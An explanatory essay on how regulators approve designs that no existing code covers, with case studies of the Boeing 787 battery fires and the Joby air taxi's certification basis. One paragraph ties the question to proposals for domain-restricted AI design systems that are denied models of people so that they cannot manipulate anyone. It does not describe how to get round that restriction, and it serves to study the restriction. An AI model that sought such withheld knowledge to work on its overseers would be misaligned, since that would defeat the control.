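# Novel designs that no existing code covers, and whether designing them requires understanding regulators

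## Designs the written rules do not cover

Governments control the safety of buildings, aircraft, reactors and medicines largely through written standards. A designer follows the standard and shows an official that the product conforms. This works well when the product resembles the earlier ones the standard was written for, but badly when it doesn't. An electric aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises on wings, or a gene-editing treatment made for a single patient, may match no written standard, or may fall under a rule written by people who never imagined it. The designer and the regulator then have to settle what counts as safe enough for that one design, mostly by arguing from the reasons behind older rules.

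It is unclear how much of that argument is engineering and how much is knowledge of the regulator. Six cases provide some evidence: the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, the Joby electric air taxi, tall timber buildings in Portland and Milwaukee, the NuScale small nuclear reactor, gene editing for one patient, and the Titan submersible.

### Why codes lag behind inventions

Canada's National Building Code originally set a minimum door width so that people could get out in a fire. A second minimum was added later, and Haysom (2000), in *Objectives in Sight*, could say only that "it appears" this one was there to make moving furniture easier. Haysom was at the Canadian Codes Centre, whose staff worked with the committees on the national codes, and still had to infer the reason. A builder who hangs ordinary doors never notices the problem, but someone who wants a new kind of opening,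 such as a panel that folds flat against the wall, needs to know which minimum is for fire escape and which is for furniture, and the numbers alone don't show this.

Rules like these are prescriptive, meaning they specify a solution. A performance rule specifies a result and leaves the solution open. Delen (2007), in *Shock of the New*, gives an example of each from Ontario's building code. The prescriptive rule requires an exit door to swing on a vertical axis, close itself and latch. The performance rule requires that an exit stair in a tall building contain no more than 1% by volume of contaminated air from the fire floor during the first two hours of a fire. A designer may meet this limit with fans, vents or anything else that works.

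Prescriptive rules have the advantage that anyone can check them. Delen, a consulting engineer, writes that when officials and designers disagreed about an exit, they settled it with a tape measure. The rules on travel distance and exit width were meant to let people leave before conditions became untenable, but nobody had to think about that aim for an ordinary floor plan. The disadvantage appears with an unusual design, because the designer has a dimension to meet but no statement of what it achieves.

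Code revisions eventually cover some new designs, but the process is slow. The International Building Code, a model code that jurisdictions across the United States adopt, changes every three years. Local adoption can take another three years or more, so the code in force may be six years old or older, according to Malinowski and Klein in *Getting to Yes*, a guide for the American timber industry. They give the example of cross-linked polyethylene pipe, which builders used widely before the code permitted it. Many jurisdictions made applicants fill out a special form just for that material. The written rules once didn't cover shopping malls and atriums either, and the case-by-case approvals that designers won for them helped shape the rules that now do.

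### The pattern of an approval outside the rules

Most codes provide for such exceptions. In American building practice, applicants file a request to use alternate materials or methods. Malinowski and Klein list what the form always requires: the rule at issue, an analysis of its intent, the reason for not following it literally, the alternative, an explanation of how the alternative meets or exceeds the intent, and a request for acceptance. The same sequence fits other fields, with some differences in terminology, and can be reduced to five steps.

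1. Identify the gap: the rule the design cannot meet, or the danger no rule addresses.
2. State what the old rule protected.
3. Propose a substitute that protects the same thing.
4. Agree with the regulator on what would prove that the substitute works.
5. Obtain an official's finding that the result is at least as safe.

In one project from the guide, designers had placed an open parking garage eight feet from a railway's property line. The code sets the fire resistance of an outer wall by its distance from the lot line, because an owner cannot control what a neighbor builds. At eight feet, the garage needed a one-hour fire-rated wall with limited openings, but an open garage needs its openings for ventilation. Where a building faces a street, the code measures to the middle of the street instead, on the assumption that the street will stay clear. The designers argued that a 95-foot railway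 corridor carrying four active tracks would stay clear too. The distance to the middle of the corridor passed the ten-foot threshold at which the code no longer requires a rated wall. The designers also added a monitored fire alarm and pointed to the garage's extra headroom, which would help hot gases disperse. The building official, the local officer who approves or refuses a design, accepted the argument.

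The fourth step in that case required no fire tests, only reasoning from how the code itself treats streets. Often the step takes much more. An official may demand tests and, where no test standard exists, may decide both the procedure and the passing mark. The official also makes the final decision, and approval on one project does not entitle an applicant to approval on the next. Because refusal is the conservative response, Malinowski and Klein advise applicants to make the case so strong that an official who rejected it would be condoning a lower level of safety. Their guide comes from an industry that wants approvals, so it is better evidence of what experienced applicants do than of how well officials judge.

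Aviation has the most settled vocabulary for handling designs that the rules do not cover. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. Under its *Order 8110.4C Chg. 6* (2017), it does so once the applicant shows that the product complies with the applicable regulations. For a new kind of product, someone must first decide which regulations apply. The certification basis is the full set of requirements that the regulator and applicant agree a particular product must meet. Aircraft that take off vertically and cruise on wings have no standards of their own. For these, the FAA's guidance document *Type Certification—Powered-lift* (July 2025) describes a basis drawn from the existing standards for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, plus further criteria that the agency finds provide equal safety.

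A means of compliance is the test, analysis or inspection that a regulator accepts as proof that a requirement is met. In that guidance, the FAA states its criteria broadly, so that they "capture the safety intent", and leaves the detailed design standard to the means of compliance, which the applicant proposes and the agency accepts or rejects. For a novel design, the applicant and the agency therefore settle in discussion much of what the written rules would specify for a conventional product.

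Equivalence is the finding that a new design is at least as safe as one that follows the written rule. It can sometimes be measured, but the International Building Code requires equivalence in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety, and of these it defines only fire resistance. The performance of the written rule may also be unknown. Delen recalls that before Ontario's 2007 code, the chief building official had to decide whether an alternative gave the "level of performance" of the ordinary rules, even though most of those rules had no stated intent and there was no guidance on what level of performance they delivered.

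### What a rule says and what it is for

Legal philosophers argued over the same gap in 1958, with a much simpler rule. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that human invention keeps adding new ones. Deduction from the words can't settle these cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the airplane example from a 1931 Supreme Court case on whether an airplane was a vehicle under a statute about stolen vehicles.

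The American legal theorist Lon Fuller disputed the idea of a settled core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined citizens who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but if the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians, the memorial interferes with neither aim. Fuller concluded that even the easy cases are easy only because readers already see, without stopping to think, what the rule is for.

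Schauer defends the text by replying that the truck is puzzling only because the word "vehicle" covers it. A proposal to plant a bed of poppies as the memorial would have raised no question. Words therefore carry meaning apart from purpose, even if the result is sometimes bad. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal, believed that most legal theorists side with Hart, and reported coming to agree with Fuller after reading Schauer's article.

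For a designer with a novel product, Hart and Fuller's disagreement about the core of a rule matters less than their views on what happens outside it. Hart held that a judge in the penumbra exercises discretion, rather as a legislator would, while Fuller held that the rule's purpose guides the judge and narrows the choice. If building officials and aviation regulators work as Hart described, an applicant has reason to learn how they tend to use their discretion. Understanding the rule's purpose might be enough if they work as Fuller described.

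But Fuller thought that understanding a rule's purpose requires knowledge about people. He gave the example of an incomplete statute, "All improvements must be promptly reported to", in which "improvement" means one thing if the sentence ends with the head nurse and another if it ends with the town planning authority. To interpret it, a reader needs to know something about how hospitals or planning offices run and the problems they face. In Fuller's account, the reader must be able to put themselves in the position of the people who drafted the rule.

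A rule can also compromise safety by requiring too little when a design does not fit its assumptions. Most new aircraft must fly a program of function and reliability tests. The FAA says that many vertical-takeoff designs, with their distributed propulsion and highly integrated controls, do not fit the assumptions behind that requirement. It expects to start from at least 300 hours of operation, and may adjust the dedicated flight testing if it agrees to other evidence, such as bench tests.

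### Whose intent

"What the rule is for" is ambiguous. It may mean what one drafter had in mind. It may mean the compromise a committee reached, which may have had no single aim. Malinowski and Klein observe that codes balance safety against cost and what builders can practically build. Or it may mean the function the rule serves now, whatever its original purpose. A door width first set for fire safety might today matter more to people in wheelchairs, and a designer who satisfied the original purpose would miss the more important one. Schauer makes a similar distinction between the purpose a reasonable reader would see in a law and the mental states of the people who enacted it.

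Canada has gone further than most countries in writing down the intent of its code provisions, but its definition of intent is still ambiguous. According to the National Research Council of Canada, an intent statement gives either what the responsible committee was trying to achieve with a provision or what code users have come to understand as the reason for it, and these can be quite different. The statements are also partly reconstructions. To produce the 2005 codes, the first with explicit objectives, committees and staff worked out the intent of each provision in the 1995 codes from the provision itself.

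Even a clear statement may not include everything needed for a finding of equivalence. The Canadian statements refer to limiting the probability of a harm, because no code can guarantee that fire or collapse will be prevented. They do not specify what probability is acceptable, so an applicant can learn from them which harms to guard against but not how much protection a design must provide.

### Four kinds of knowledge

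The six cases can be compared by four things a designer might have to know. This division is made for this comparison and is not an established taxonomy, and the boundaries between the four are not sharp.

Hazard knowledge concerns the physical or biological harm that a rule guards against. In another of Malinowski and Klein's projects, a wooden wall interrupted a ceiling membrane that would hold back fire for 23 minutes. The applicants used published charring rates for wood (about two minutes to ignite, then 0.8 millimeters a minute for eight minutes, then 0.6) to calculate that a fire would need 141 minutes to get through the gypsum board and the two wooden plates at the top of the wall. The charring rates do not depend on who the official is, but the choice of 23 minutes as the figure to beat was an assumption about the code's purpose.

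A rule's recorded purpose is the reason its makers wrote down for it. Canada's fire code required storage tanks to stand on the ground or on concrete, masonry or steel, and gave no reason. Haysom sketched an intent statement explaining that combustible supports might feed a fire under the tank until the tank failed. A designer who reads that statement knows that preservative-treated wood is unsuitable and has at least some idea of what might be suitable. Intent statements can appear years after the code. Canada published its 2020 codes in March 2022, as Fire Fighting in Canada's *New national model codes prioritize safety, accessibility, climate readiness* (2022) reported, but the matching intent statements came out only around October 2025, when British Columbia's architectural institute (AIBC) issued the notice *Now Available* (2025).

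An agency's practice is how it actually reads its rules, weighs evidence and changes its mind. Canada's objective-based codes explicitly allowed alternative solutions as one of two ways to comply. After 18 months of working with the codes, Delen found that "we have always done it this way" was still the prevailing attitude among the authorities who had to approve such solutions. A designer who had read only the code would not have expected that attitude.

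Knowledge of individual officials means knowing what particular decision-makers believe, want or fear. Many building officials will help an applicant look for a solution, but Malinowski and Klein warn against misreading them. An official who is "thinking out loud" does not want to be held responsible for the idea, and an applicant who later presents it as the official's direction may lose the approval. To follow that advice, an applicant has to judge what a particular official meant in a particular conversation. In a small building department, where one official handles every request, knowing the department's practice may be the same as knowing that official.

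The question now matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would make powerful design systems safer by denying them knowledge of people and institutions, partly so that they are less able to manipulate anyone. Such a system, called a domain-restricted AI, would have knowledge of its technical field but no human models, meaning any internal representation, explicit or implicit, that predicts what people think, want or do. If knowledge of hazards is enough to get a novel design approved, the restriction does little to hinder the system. Recorded purpose is a harder case because it consists of people's accounts of their own aims. If approval depends on practice or on individual officials, either the system needs some of the knowledge its makers meant to withhold, or people must do that part of the work.

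## Lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 is in most respects an ordinary two-engine airliner, and the FAA's existing standards covered most of it, but its batteries were new. In September 2004, Boeing told the agency it intended to use lithium-ion cells in the main battery, which powers selected electronics, and in an identical battery that starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. The gap in the rules was very small, since it involved only one new component in a familiar product. The fullest account of what followed is *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal investigating agency independent of the FAA.

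Section 21.16 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Special conditions*, covers gaps like this. It applies when the FAA finds its standards inadequate or inappropriate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". The agency then writes special conditions containing the standards it finds necessary "to establish a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". A special condition has the force of a regulation but applies to one design, and the applicant must meet it in addition to the ordinary rules. Aircraft of a "special class", which have no standards of their own, follow a different route. Section 21.16 was still in the Code in July 2026.

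The FAA office handling the certification develops the conditions with the applicant's full participation, so the company seeking approval helps define the requirements it must meet. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else knows the design as well.

### What the older rules took for granted

According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), which set the 787's battery requirements, the agency carried over its basic battery rules for large airplanes from earlier regulations in 1965, changing little but the wording. It added two paragraphs on nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after a series of fires and failures in small airplanes.

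These rules were written for lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries, whose electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes) does not burn. The FAA had a separate rule on fire protection for flammable fluids, but had never applied it to the batteries of large airplanes. Some lithium-ion cells use a flammable electrolyte. They are also much more prone to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure.

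A 787 battery cell contains three flattened rolls of coated copper and aluminum foil, with a thin plastic separator between the layers. If the separator fails at one spot, it causes a short circuit. The current heats that spot, and the heat destroys more of the separator. The other two rolls then discharge into the damaged one. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company working for the NTSB, short-circuited one roll of a cell this way at 77°F. The cell reached about 150°F in 5 seconds, 500°F in 27 seconds and 610°F in a minute and a half.

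The battery holds eight of these cells in two rows of four. In other tests, the separator melted at about 266°F, so a cell in runaway is easily hot enough to set off its neighbor. This spread, called propagation, turns the loss of one cell into the loss of the whole battery and releases far more heat, smoke and flammable liquid.

### The conditions of 2007

The FAA issued Special Conditions No. 25-359-SC on September 28, 2007, which resembled conditions it had adopted for the Airbus A380 the year before. The FAA explained the dangers of overcharging, over-discharging and flammable electrolyte at some length. The other hazards in this table come from the wording of the conditions.

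| No. | Requirement | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cells stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during failures of the charging or monitoring system unless these are extremely remote; no explosion follows such failures | Overcharging deposits unstable metallic lithium, which can ignite |
| 2 | The design precludes "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure" | Thermal runaway |
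| 3 | Explosive or toxic gases do not build up in hazardous quantities | Poisoning or explosion |
| 4 | The installation meets the existing rule on flammable fluids | Leaking electrolyte feeds a fire |
| 5 | Escaping corrosive fluids or gases do not cause a major failure | Damage to structure, wiring or nearby systems |
| 6 | The installation prevents hazardous effects from the greatest heat a short circuit can produce, in the battery or in individual cells | Heat damage to structure or essential systems |
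| 7 | A system controls charging automatically, and another detects overheating or battery failure and disconnects the charger | Overcharging and overheating |
| 8 | The crew gets a warning when the charge of a battery needed for safe operation is too low for dispatch | A battery that cannot deliver power when needed |
| 9 | Maintenance includes capacity checks and proper storage of spares | Hidden loss of capacity, including in spares stored at low charge |

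Only the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, commented on the FAA's proposed conditions. It attached an FAA study that had found a fairly small fire could make a lithium-ion cell vent flammable electrolyte. The union wanted gases kept out of the cabin and a way for the crew to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that the conditions already limited gases to less than hazardous quantities everywhere on the airplane and were meant to prevent battery fires altogether. It issued the conditions as proposed.

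### Two failures in nine days

The 787 entered service in 2011. On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport after all the passengers had left. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw two small flames at the front of the APU battery. The airplane had been delivered less than three weeks earlier and had flown 169 hours. Firefighters took about an hour and forty minutes to bring the fire under control, and one received a minor burn.

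On January 16, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing out of Yamaguchi for Tokyo. The crew diverted to Takamatsu, and four of the 137 people aboard suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. Japan's two 787 operators grounded their fleets that day, a total of 24 aircraft according to the Los Angeles Times' *All Boeing 787 Dreamliner jets in Japan grounded* (2013). The FAA grounded U.S. 787s the same day, and authorities elsewhere followed.

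In Boston, a short circuit inside one cell (number 5 or 6) started a runaway that spread to the other seven. The NTSB could not determine what caused the short, but it found that the cell manufacturer's process allowed wrinkles in the foil and stray metal particles, either of which can cause one. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA), which took part in the inquiry, agreed that the runaway had spread but objected that nobody had found such particles in the failed battery. Japan's transport safety board, the JTSB (2014), concluded that the Takamatsu runaway very likely began in cell 6.

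### What Boeing assumed and how it tested the assumption

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the system that included the batteries, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to develop and make them. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed a battery venting smoke with fire as catastrophic, and smoke without fire as hazardous. It identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without fire, and that the ventilation system would deal with the smoke.

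This assumption rested mainly on one test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a fully charged cell inside a preproduction battery. The cell vented smoke, and the neighboring cells warmed up but did not vent.

The test differed from service in ways that turned out to matter. GS Yuasa had not connected the battery case to an electrical ground, as the airplane did, and ran the test at the temperature of the equipment bay on a typical flight, well below the battery's permitted maximum of 158°F. The battery also lacked some features of the final design. After the 2013 failures, American and Japanese investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions, with these results, as the NTSB reports them:

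| Test | Case grounded | Temperature | Runaway spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the bay in flight (about 50–59°F) | No |
| UL | Yes | 52–57°F | No |
| UL | No | 158°F | Yes, to every cell |
| JTSB | No | 86°F | No |
| JTSB | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 158°F | Yes |

The table has only one trial per row, so it can't separate the effects of grounding and temperature with much confidence, but it suggests that either can determine whether a failure spreads. Adding the ground wire in 2006 might not have revealed the problem, since the failure didn't spread in UL's grounded test at a similar temperature. GS Yuasa would have needed to run several trials under the worst conditions the battery could meet in service.

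Other evidence seemed to support the nail test's result, but it was limited. In 2009, a cell vented without setting off its neighbors, but this was an accident during a test of the 787's electrical system. GS Yuasa also overcharged and over-discharged batteries, short-circuited them from outside and stored them at 185°F. A Boeing representative later testified that the company had used "state of the art" testing. No cell went into runaway in GS Yuasa's abuse tests, so they could not show what would happen after one did.

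In November 2006, the month of the nail test, a development battery went into thermal runaway and caused a fire at Securaplane, which made the charger. Investigators suspected a short circuit inside a cell, followed by overcharging of at least one other. GS Yuasa and Thales responded by adding ways to interrupt charging, and after the 2009 event they again improved the protection against improper charging. Neither change addressed how a short circuit inside one cell would affect the other seven. The FAA knew of both events.

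### The predicted rate and the observed rate

Boeing required the probabilities of smoke and of gas each to be below 1 in 10 million. It estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, a figure that came from GS Yuasa. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service, and none had vented, so it used statistical methods to estimate a rate. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how heavily the industrial and aircraft cells were used, or of their operating environments. Industrial cells, for instance, do not go through the pressure changes of a flight.

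By the day of the Takamatsu event, the fleet had flown 51,662 hours and two batteries had vented, or one for every 25,831 hours. That is about 390 times the predicted rate of one per 10 million hours. If the prediction was per battery, the ratio is about 190, because each airplane carried two batteries.

Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, as is usually assumed, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 390 runs from roughly 50 to 1,400. Bad luck is still a poor explanation, because if the prediction had been correct for the airplane as a whole, the chance of two or more events in so few hours would have been about 1 in 75,000.

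### What the FAA missed

The FAA approved Boeing's certification plan, tests and safety assessment without requiring a test that forced a cell into thermal runaway. Condition 2 prohibited runaway, but no document that the FAA and Boeing had agreed on linked that condition to a hazard, the assumptions about that hazard, a design requirement and a test. Writing out those links would probably have made the missing test obvious, but the FAA did not ask for this in its guidance to its certification engineers.

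The assessment also never explicitly stated its assumption that runaway would not spread. FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorized to act for the agency reviewed the assessment, but neither group caught the omission. The NTSB found no discussion of the assumption in the available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA. It attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit and to the FAA's failure to notice this.

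One well-supported reading is that the conditions stated the right purpose but the proof was inadequate. Condition 2 prohibited exactly what happened in Boston, and condition 6 specifically mentioned short circuits in individual cells. When Boeing redesigned the battery in 2013, the FAA again required the company to show compliance with the applicable regulations and special conditions. By Boeing's description, the new tests were consistent with the NTSB's later advice to force a cell into thermal runaway in a realistic installation, under the conditions that produce the most severe result. The FAA could apparently get a much safer battery by demanding better evidence that it met the same purpose.

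The conditions were also incomplete. Condition 2 required the design to preclude runaway but did not specify any protection for the airplane if runaway happened anyway. Condition 6 addressed that case, but only for heat. The NTSB observed that the conditions did not require as much protection as Boeing later added with a steel enclosure.

Condition 1 called for "safe cell temperatures", but no aviation standard explained how to determine them. Boeing set the maximum at 158°F, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other airplanes. UL found that cells began to heat themselves at 144°F. The BEA disputed this, saying that heating at that temperature was too slow for UL's instrument to measure reliably, and put the figure for a fully charged cell at 185°F. Even if the BEA is right and 158°F was low enough, Boeing had taken the number from batteries with a different chemistry.

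The FAA approved a battery that could burn because the proof was inadequate, and the airplane had little protection when the battery caught fire because there was no requirement for containment. In Boston, the ventilation also failed. The APU was the only source of power at the gate, and when it shut down, the valves that should have directed the smoke overboard stopped working.

### Agreement on a mistake

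Boeing and the FAA had agreed on the conditions, the means of compliance and the finding that the battery complied, but their agreement rested on a false belief about lithium-ion cells, so it didn't make the battery safe. As far as the records show, nobody asked the FAA to accept this belief. Both sides worked from an assessment that didn't address it.

Understanding the FAA better would not have helped Boeing. The purpose of condition 2 was plain from its wording, and a designer who understood the FAA's practice perfectly would have predicted that its engineers would accept this battery. Boeing didn't know enough about the battery's hazards, and a designer who understood the FAA well might even have been less likely to investigate them, knowing that the agency wasn't going to ask.

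A second reviewer gives less protection than it seems to when both reviewers read the same document and rely on the same test. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA bring in a panel of independent experts early in the certification of new technology. A later review by the FAA and Boeing concluded in March 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". That may be true of the airplane as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with a battery that vented at hundreds of times the predicted rate.

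Guidance for this situation already existed. A draft FAA circular, which Boeing said it had followed, advised extra conservatism wherever a critical assumption could not be fully justified. An industry standard of the time suggested showing that the design would limit the harm if an assumption proved wrong. Designers and regulators can follow both pieces of advice without knowing which assumption is wrong.

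### The redesign

The 2013 redesign largely followed that approach. Boeing still did not know what had caused the short circuits, so it changed the battery at three levels. To make a cell failure less likely, it isolated each cell electrically, narrowed the voltage range, improved drainage and tightened manufacturing checks. To stop a failure from spreading, it put more insulation between the cells and added vents to the battery case. To protect the airplane if those measures failed, it sealed the case inside a stainless steel enclosure, with a disc that bursts under pressure and a titanium duct that carries heat and gas outside.

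The FAA approved the changes on April 19, 2013. Its order requiring them before American 787s could fly again took effect a week later. The new design was first tested in service on January 14, 2014, when a cell in a redesigned main battery overheated and vented on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita. This time the airplane was protected. Preliminary information indicated that only one cell had vented and that the enclosure had held the electrolyte.

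In 2008, an industry committee that included Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa published DO-311, a standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. The FAA accepted it as a means of complying with special conditions like those for the 787's battery. In August 2014, the agency told the NTSB that it was working with the committee on a revision that would add a test forcing a single cell into thermal runaway. Until the revision was ready, the FAA would set acceptable tests for each new applicant through issue papers, the documents in which it works out how a particular design should comply. The NTSB welcomed the revision but worried that a standard for the battery alone might overlook how it is installed in the airplane, as the 2006 nail test had.

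The FAA also continued to regulate lithium batteries one airplane model at a time. Its *Special Conditions* (2017) for the 787-9, a later version of the airplane, covered non-rechargeable lithium batteries.

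## The Joby electric air taxi

The 787's battery was one new component in a familiar airplane, whereas Joby Aviation's air taxi is almost entirely new. The Model JAS4-1 weighs up to 4,800 pounds at takeoff and carries a pilot and four passengers. It has an ordinary wing, a V-shaped tail and six electric engines, each turning a five-bladed propeller. The engines tilt, so the propellers can lift the aircraft like a helicopter's rotors and then swing forward to pull it while the wing carries the weight. The industry calls such aircraft eVTOLs (electric vertical takeoff and landing).

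The FAA has separate standards for small airplanes (part 23 of its regulations) and small helicopters (part 27). Neither covers the stage between takeoff and cruise, when the JAS4-1's propellers and wing share its weight in changing proportions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), which set the requirements for the aircraft, include the agency's replies to public comments. Two commenters pointed out that a propeller changing direction in flight could put loads on the structure that neither part considers.

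The controls don't fit the older standards either. In a conventional small airplane, the engines provide thrust, while movable surfaces on the wings and tail steer the plane. Because the JAS4-1's propellers help do both, an engine failure can also be a control failure, and the FAA agreed to treat the propellers and engines as part of the flight control system.

### A basis made from borrowed parts

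For special-class aircraft, section 21.17(b) of Title 14 lets the FAA combine new criteria of equivalent safety with the parts of its existing standards it finds "appropriate and applicable to the specific type design". The new criteria go directly into the certification basis, so the agency does not need special conditions like those it wrote for the 787's battery.

For Joby's air taxi, the FAA took many rules unchanged from the standards for small airplanes, engines and propellers. It wrote new ones, numbered with the prefix "JS4", where no existing rule suited the aircraft's modes of flight, its electric engines or its propellers. Many of the new rules are broadly worded performance rules. The FAA had not accepted any industry standards for such aircraft, so it planned to use issue papers to agree with Joby on the means of compliance.

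When the criteria contain numbers, the FAA often took them from its existing standards. After commenters asked for a minimum wind in which the aircraft must remain controllable, it chose 17 knots from any direction, consistent with its helicopter standards. Some commenters wanted the aircraft to withstand striking a heavier bird than the FAA had proposed, some a lighter one, and some wanted no bird requirement at all. The FAA kept the 2.2-pound bird from its standards for large helicopters because it expected air taxis to meet more birds than usual and because that level had proved sufficient in service. It dropped a proposed requirement for a device to scare birds away because it lacked the data to justify one.

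Borrowing was harder for the forces the structure must withstand in maneuvers. The rule requires designers to consider service history, and the JAS4-1 has none. The FAA agreed that the history should come from both helicopters and small airplanes. That is a reasonable starting point, but neither type spends time switching between vertical and wing-borne flight. Boeing had similarly relied on data from industrial cells to estimate how often a 787 battery cell would vent.

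### The change of route in 2022

Joby applied for a type certificate on November 2, 2018, and agreed on a certification basis with the FAA in 2020. At that time, eVTOL developers planned to certify their aircraft as normal airplanes under part 23. In April 2022, the FAA told the industry that it would instead certify winged eVTOLs as "powered-lift", a special class under section 21.17(b). Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that this surprised developers because FAA executives had led them to expect the airplane category.

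The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, examined the episode in a 2023 report. The FAA had defined powered-lift aircraft more than two decades earlier but had never written airworthiness standards or operating rules for them. Auditors found that this gap led to "significant internal debates" and that the agency made limited progress in choosing a certification route for over four years. They also criticized the FAA for catching the industry by surprise.

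*DOT*, FLYING's article on the audit, adds that the reversal came one year after the FAA had decided to scrap the powered-lift category and followed a few changes of senior personnel. The FAA accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations, but an official disputed the auditors' description of its internal discussions.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Vertical Flight Society's *FAA Changes Course on eVTOL Certification* attributes the reversal to a review by Flight Standards, the part of the FAA that oversees pilots and operators. The review began around the time Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, announced his retirement in February 2022. A few months earlier, he had publicly described the plan to use part 23. AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria* cites a Reuters report that the audit, then still under way, had prompted the change. Both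 explanations could be true. In its own statement of May 9, 2022, the FAA presented the change as a simpler path for applicants and as part of a broader effort to enable operations, including the certification of pilots. Graves (2022), a congressman writing to the White House budget office that August, called the change "sudden" and said he had criticized it.

An engineer could not have predicted this change from the aircraft, because its wing, engines and hazards stayed the same. The written rules didn't settle the matter either, because they contained a definition that fitted the JAS4-1 but had no accompanying standards, and airplane standards that fitted only partly. A careful reader could have identified both routes without knowing which one the FAA would choose.

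Knowledge of individual officials might even have misled a designer, because in late 2021 the head of the FAA was publicly describing the route the agency would soon abandon. Knowing that FAA staff disagreed among themselves would have been more useful, because a company could then have prepared for either outcome.

The change seems to have affected procedure more than engineering. The final criteria kept many of part 23's performance-based requirements, some word for word, although AVweb had reported at the time of the change that eVTOLs would lose them. The larger consequence was that the FAA now needed rules for the pilots and operators of powered-lift aircraft. The FAA says most of these rules took effect on January 21, 2025.

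Joby's application, normally valid for three years, had also expired. The FAA extended it and updated the certification basis to the rules in force on June 14, 2022. It published proposed criteria that November, and 46 commenters responded, including rival manufacturers and the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Only one organization had commented on the 787's battery conditions. The FAA issued the final criteria in March 2024, with many changes that commenters had requested.

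### What gliding and autorotation have in common

An airplane can glide if its engines stop. A helicopter can autorotate, which means that air flowing up through the rotor keeps the blades turning as the aircraft descends, and the pilot uses the blades' stored energy to soften the landing. The JAS4-1 has a wing, but when hovering it moves too slowly to glide, and its propellers are much smaller than a helicopter's rotor. A rule that specifically required gliding or autorotation might not suit it throughout a flight.

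The FAA therefore considered what gliding and autorotation achieve, and said that both minimize forward and vertical speed while still letting the aircraft steer to an emergency landing. It based a new term, "controlled emergency landing", on this description, and says the term is meant to provide an equivalent to the gliding rules for airplanes and the autorotation rules for helicopters. The aircraft must be able to change direction toward a landing area and must reasonably protect its occupants from serious injury. The landing may damage the aircraft, as long as the occupants can still get out.

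One commenter wanted the FAA to require only a controlled descent, without the ability to choose where to land. An aircraft hanging from a parachute might meet that weaker requirement. The FAA refused because steering to a landing area was part of what it wanted to preserve. It did remove the reference to the pilot from the definition, so that the requirement applied to the aircraft's capabilities, and it addressed the skill required of the pilot elsewhere.

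The FAA's answer to another comment is less convincing. The commenter asked for protection for people on the ground, because companies plan to fly these aircraft over crowded cities. The FAA replied that protecting occupants from serious injury "inherently provides a level of protection" for others. But an aircraft that came down gently in a busy street could injure pedestrians without injuring its passengers. The FAA based its approach on the small-airplane standards. A substitute designed to match an older rule can repeat that rule's omissions, even when the new product will operate where those omissions matter more.

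The FAA also broadened the final requirement, so the aircraft must be capable of such a landing whenever it can't provide the thrust needed to continue safely, whatever the cause. The agency specifically mentions mismanagement in the cockpit, exhausted energy and improper maintenance. Calculations of component failure rates don't normally account for a pilot draining the batteries.

### From loss of thrust to change of thrust

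Older standards refer to a "loss of thrust", which the FAA explained traditionally meant the complete failure of an engine. Designing for that made sense when continued flight depended on a few engines. The FAA kept the phrase in the proposed criteria, and commenters said they could not tell what a "critical loss of thrust" meant on an aircraft like Joby's.

Simplified arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose the aircraft hovers at its maximum weight and its six propellers share the load equally, lifting 800 pounds each. If one engine stops, the other five must lift 960 pounds each. If the flight computer also has to shut down the opposite engine to keep the aircraft level, the remaining four must lift 1,200 pounds each, 50 percent more than before. The older rules took this general kind of failure into account.

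Suppose instead that every engine works but one tilting mount sticks 30 degrees forward of vertical. Its propeller still produces its full 800 pounds of thrust, but only about 693 pounds act upward, while 400 pounds push the aircraft forward. A fault in the control system could also make an engine produce more thrust than the pilot commanded. A designer who protected the aircraft only against stopped engines could miss both failures.

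The FAA concluded that the assumptions behind the older requirements were "no longer valid" for distributed propulsion, in which many engines produce thrust under computer control. It replaced the phrase with "critical change of thrust", which covers the amount of thrust and its direction. An aircraft may have more than one such change, because the failure that most reduces the rate of climb may not be the one that makes the aircraft hardest to control. The FAA requires a dedicated assessment because the usual analysis of system failures would not identify every case.

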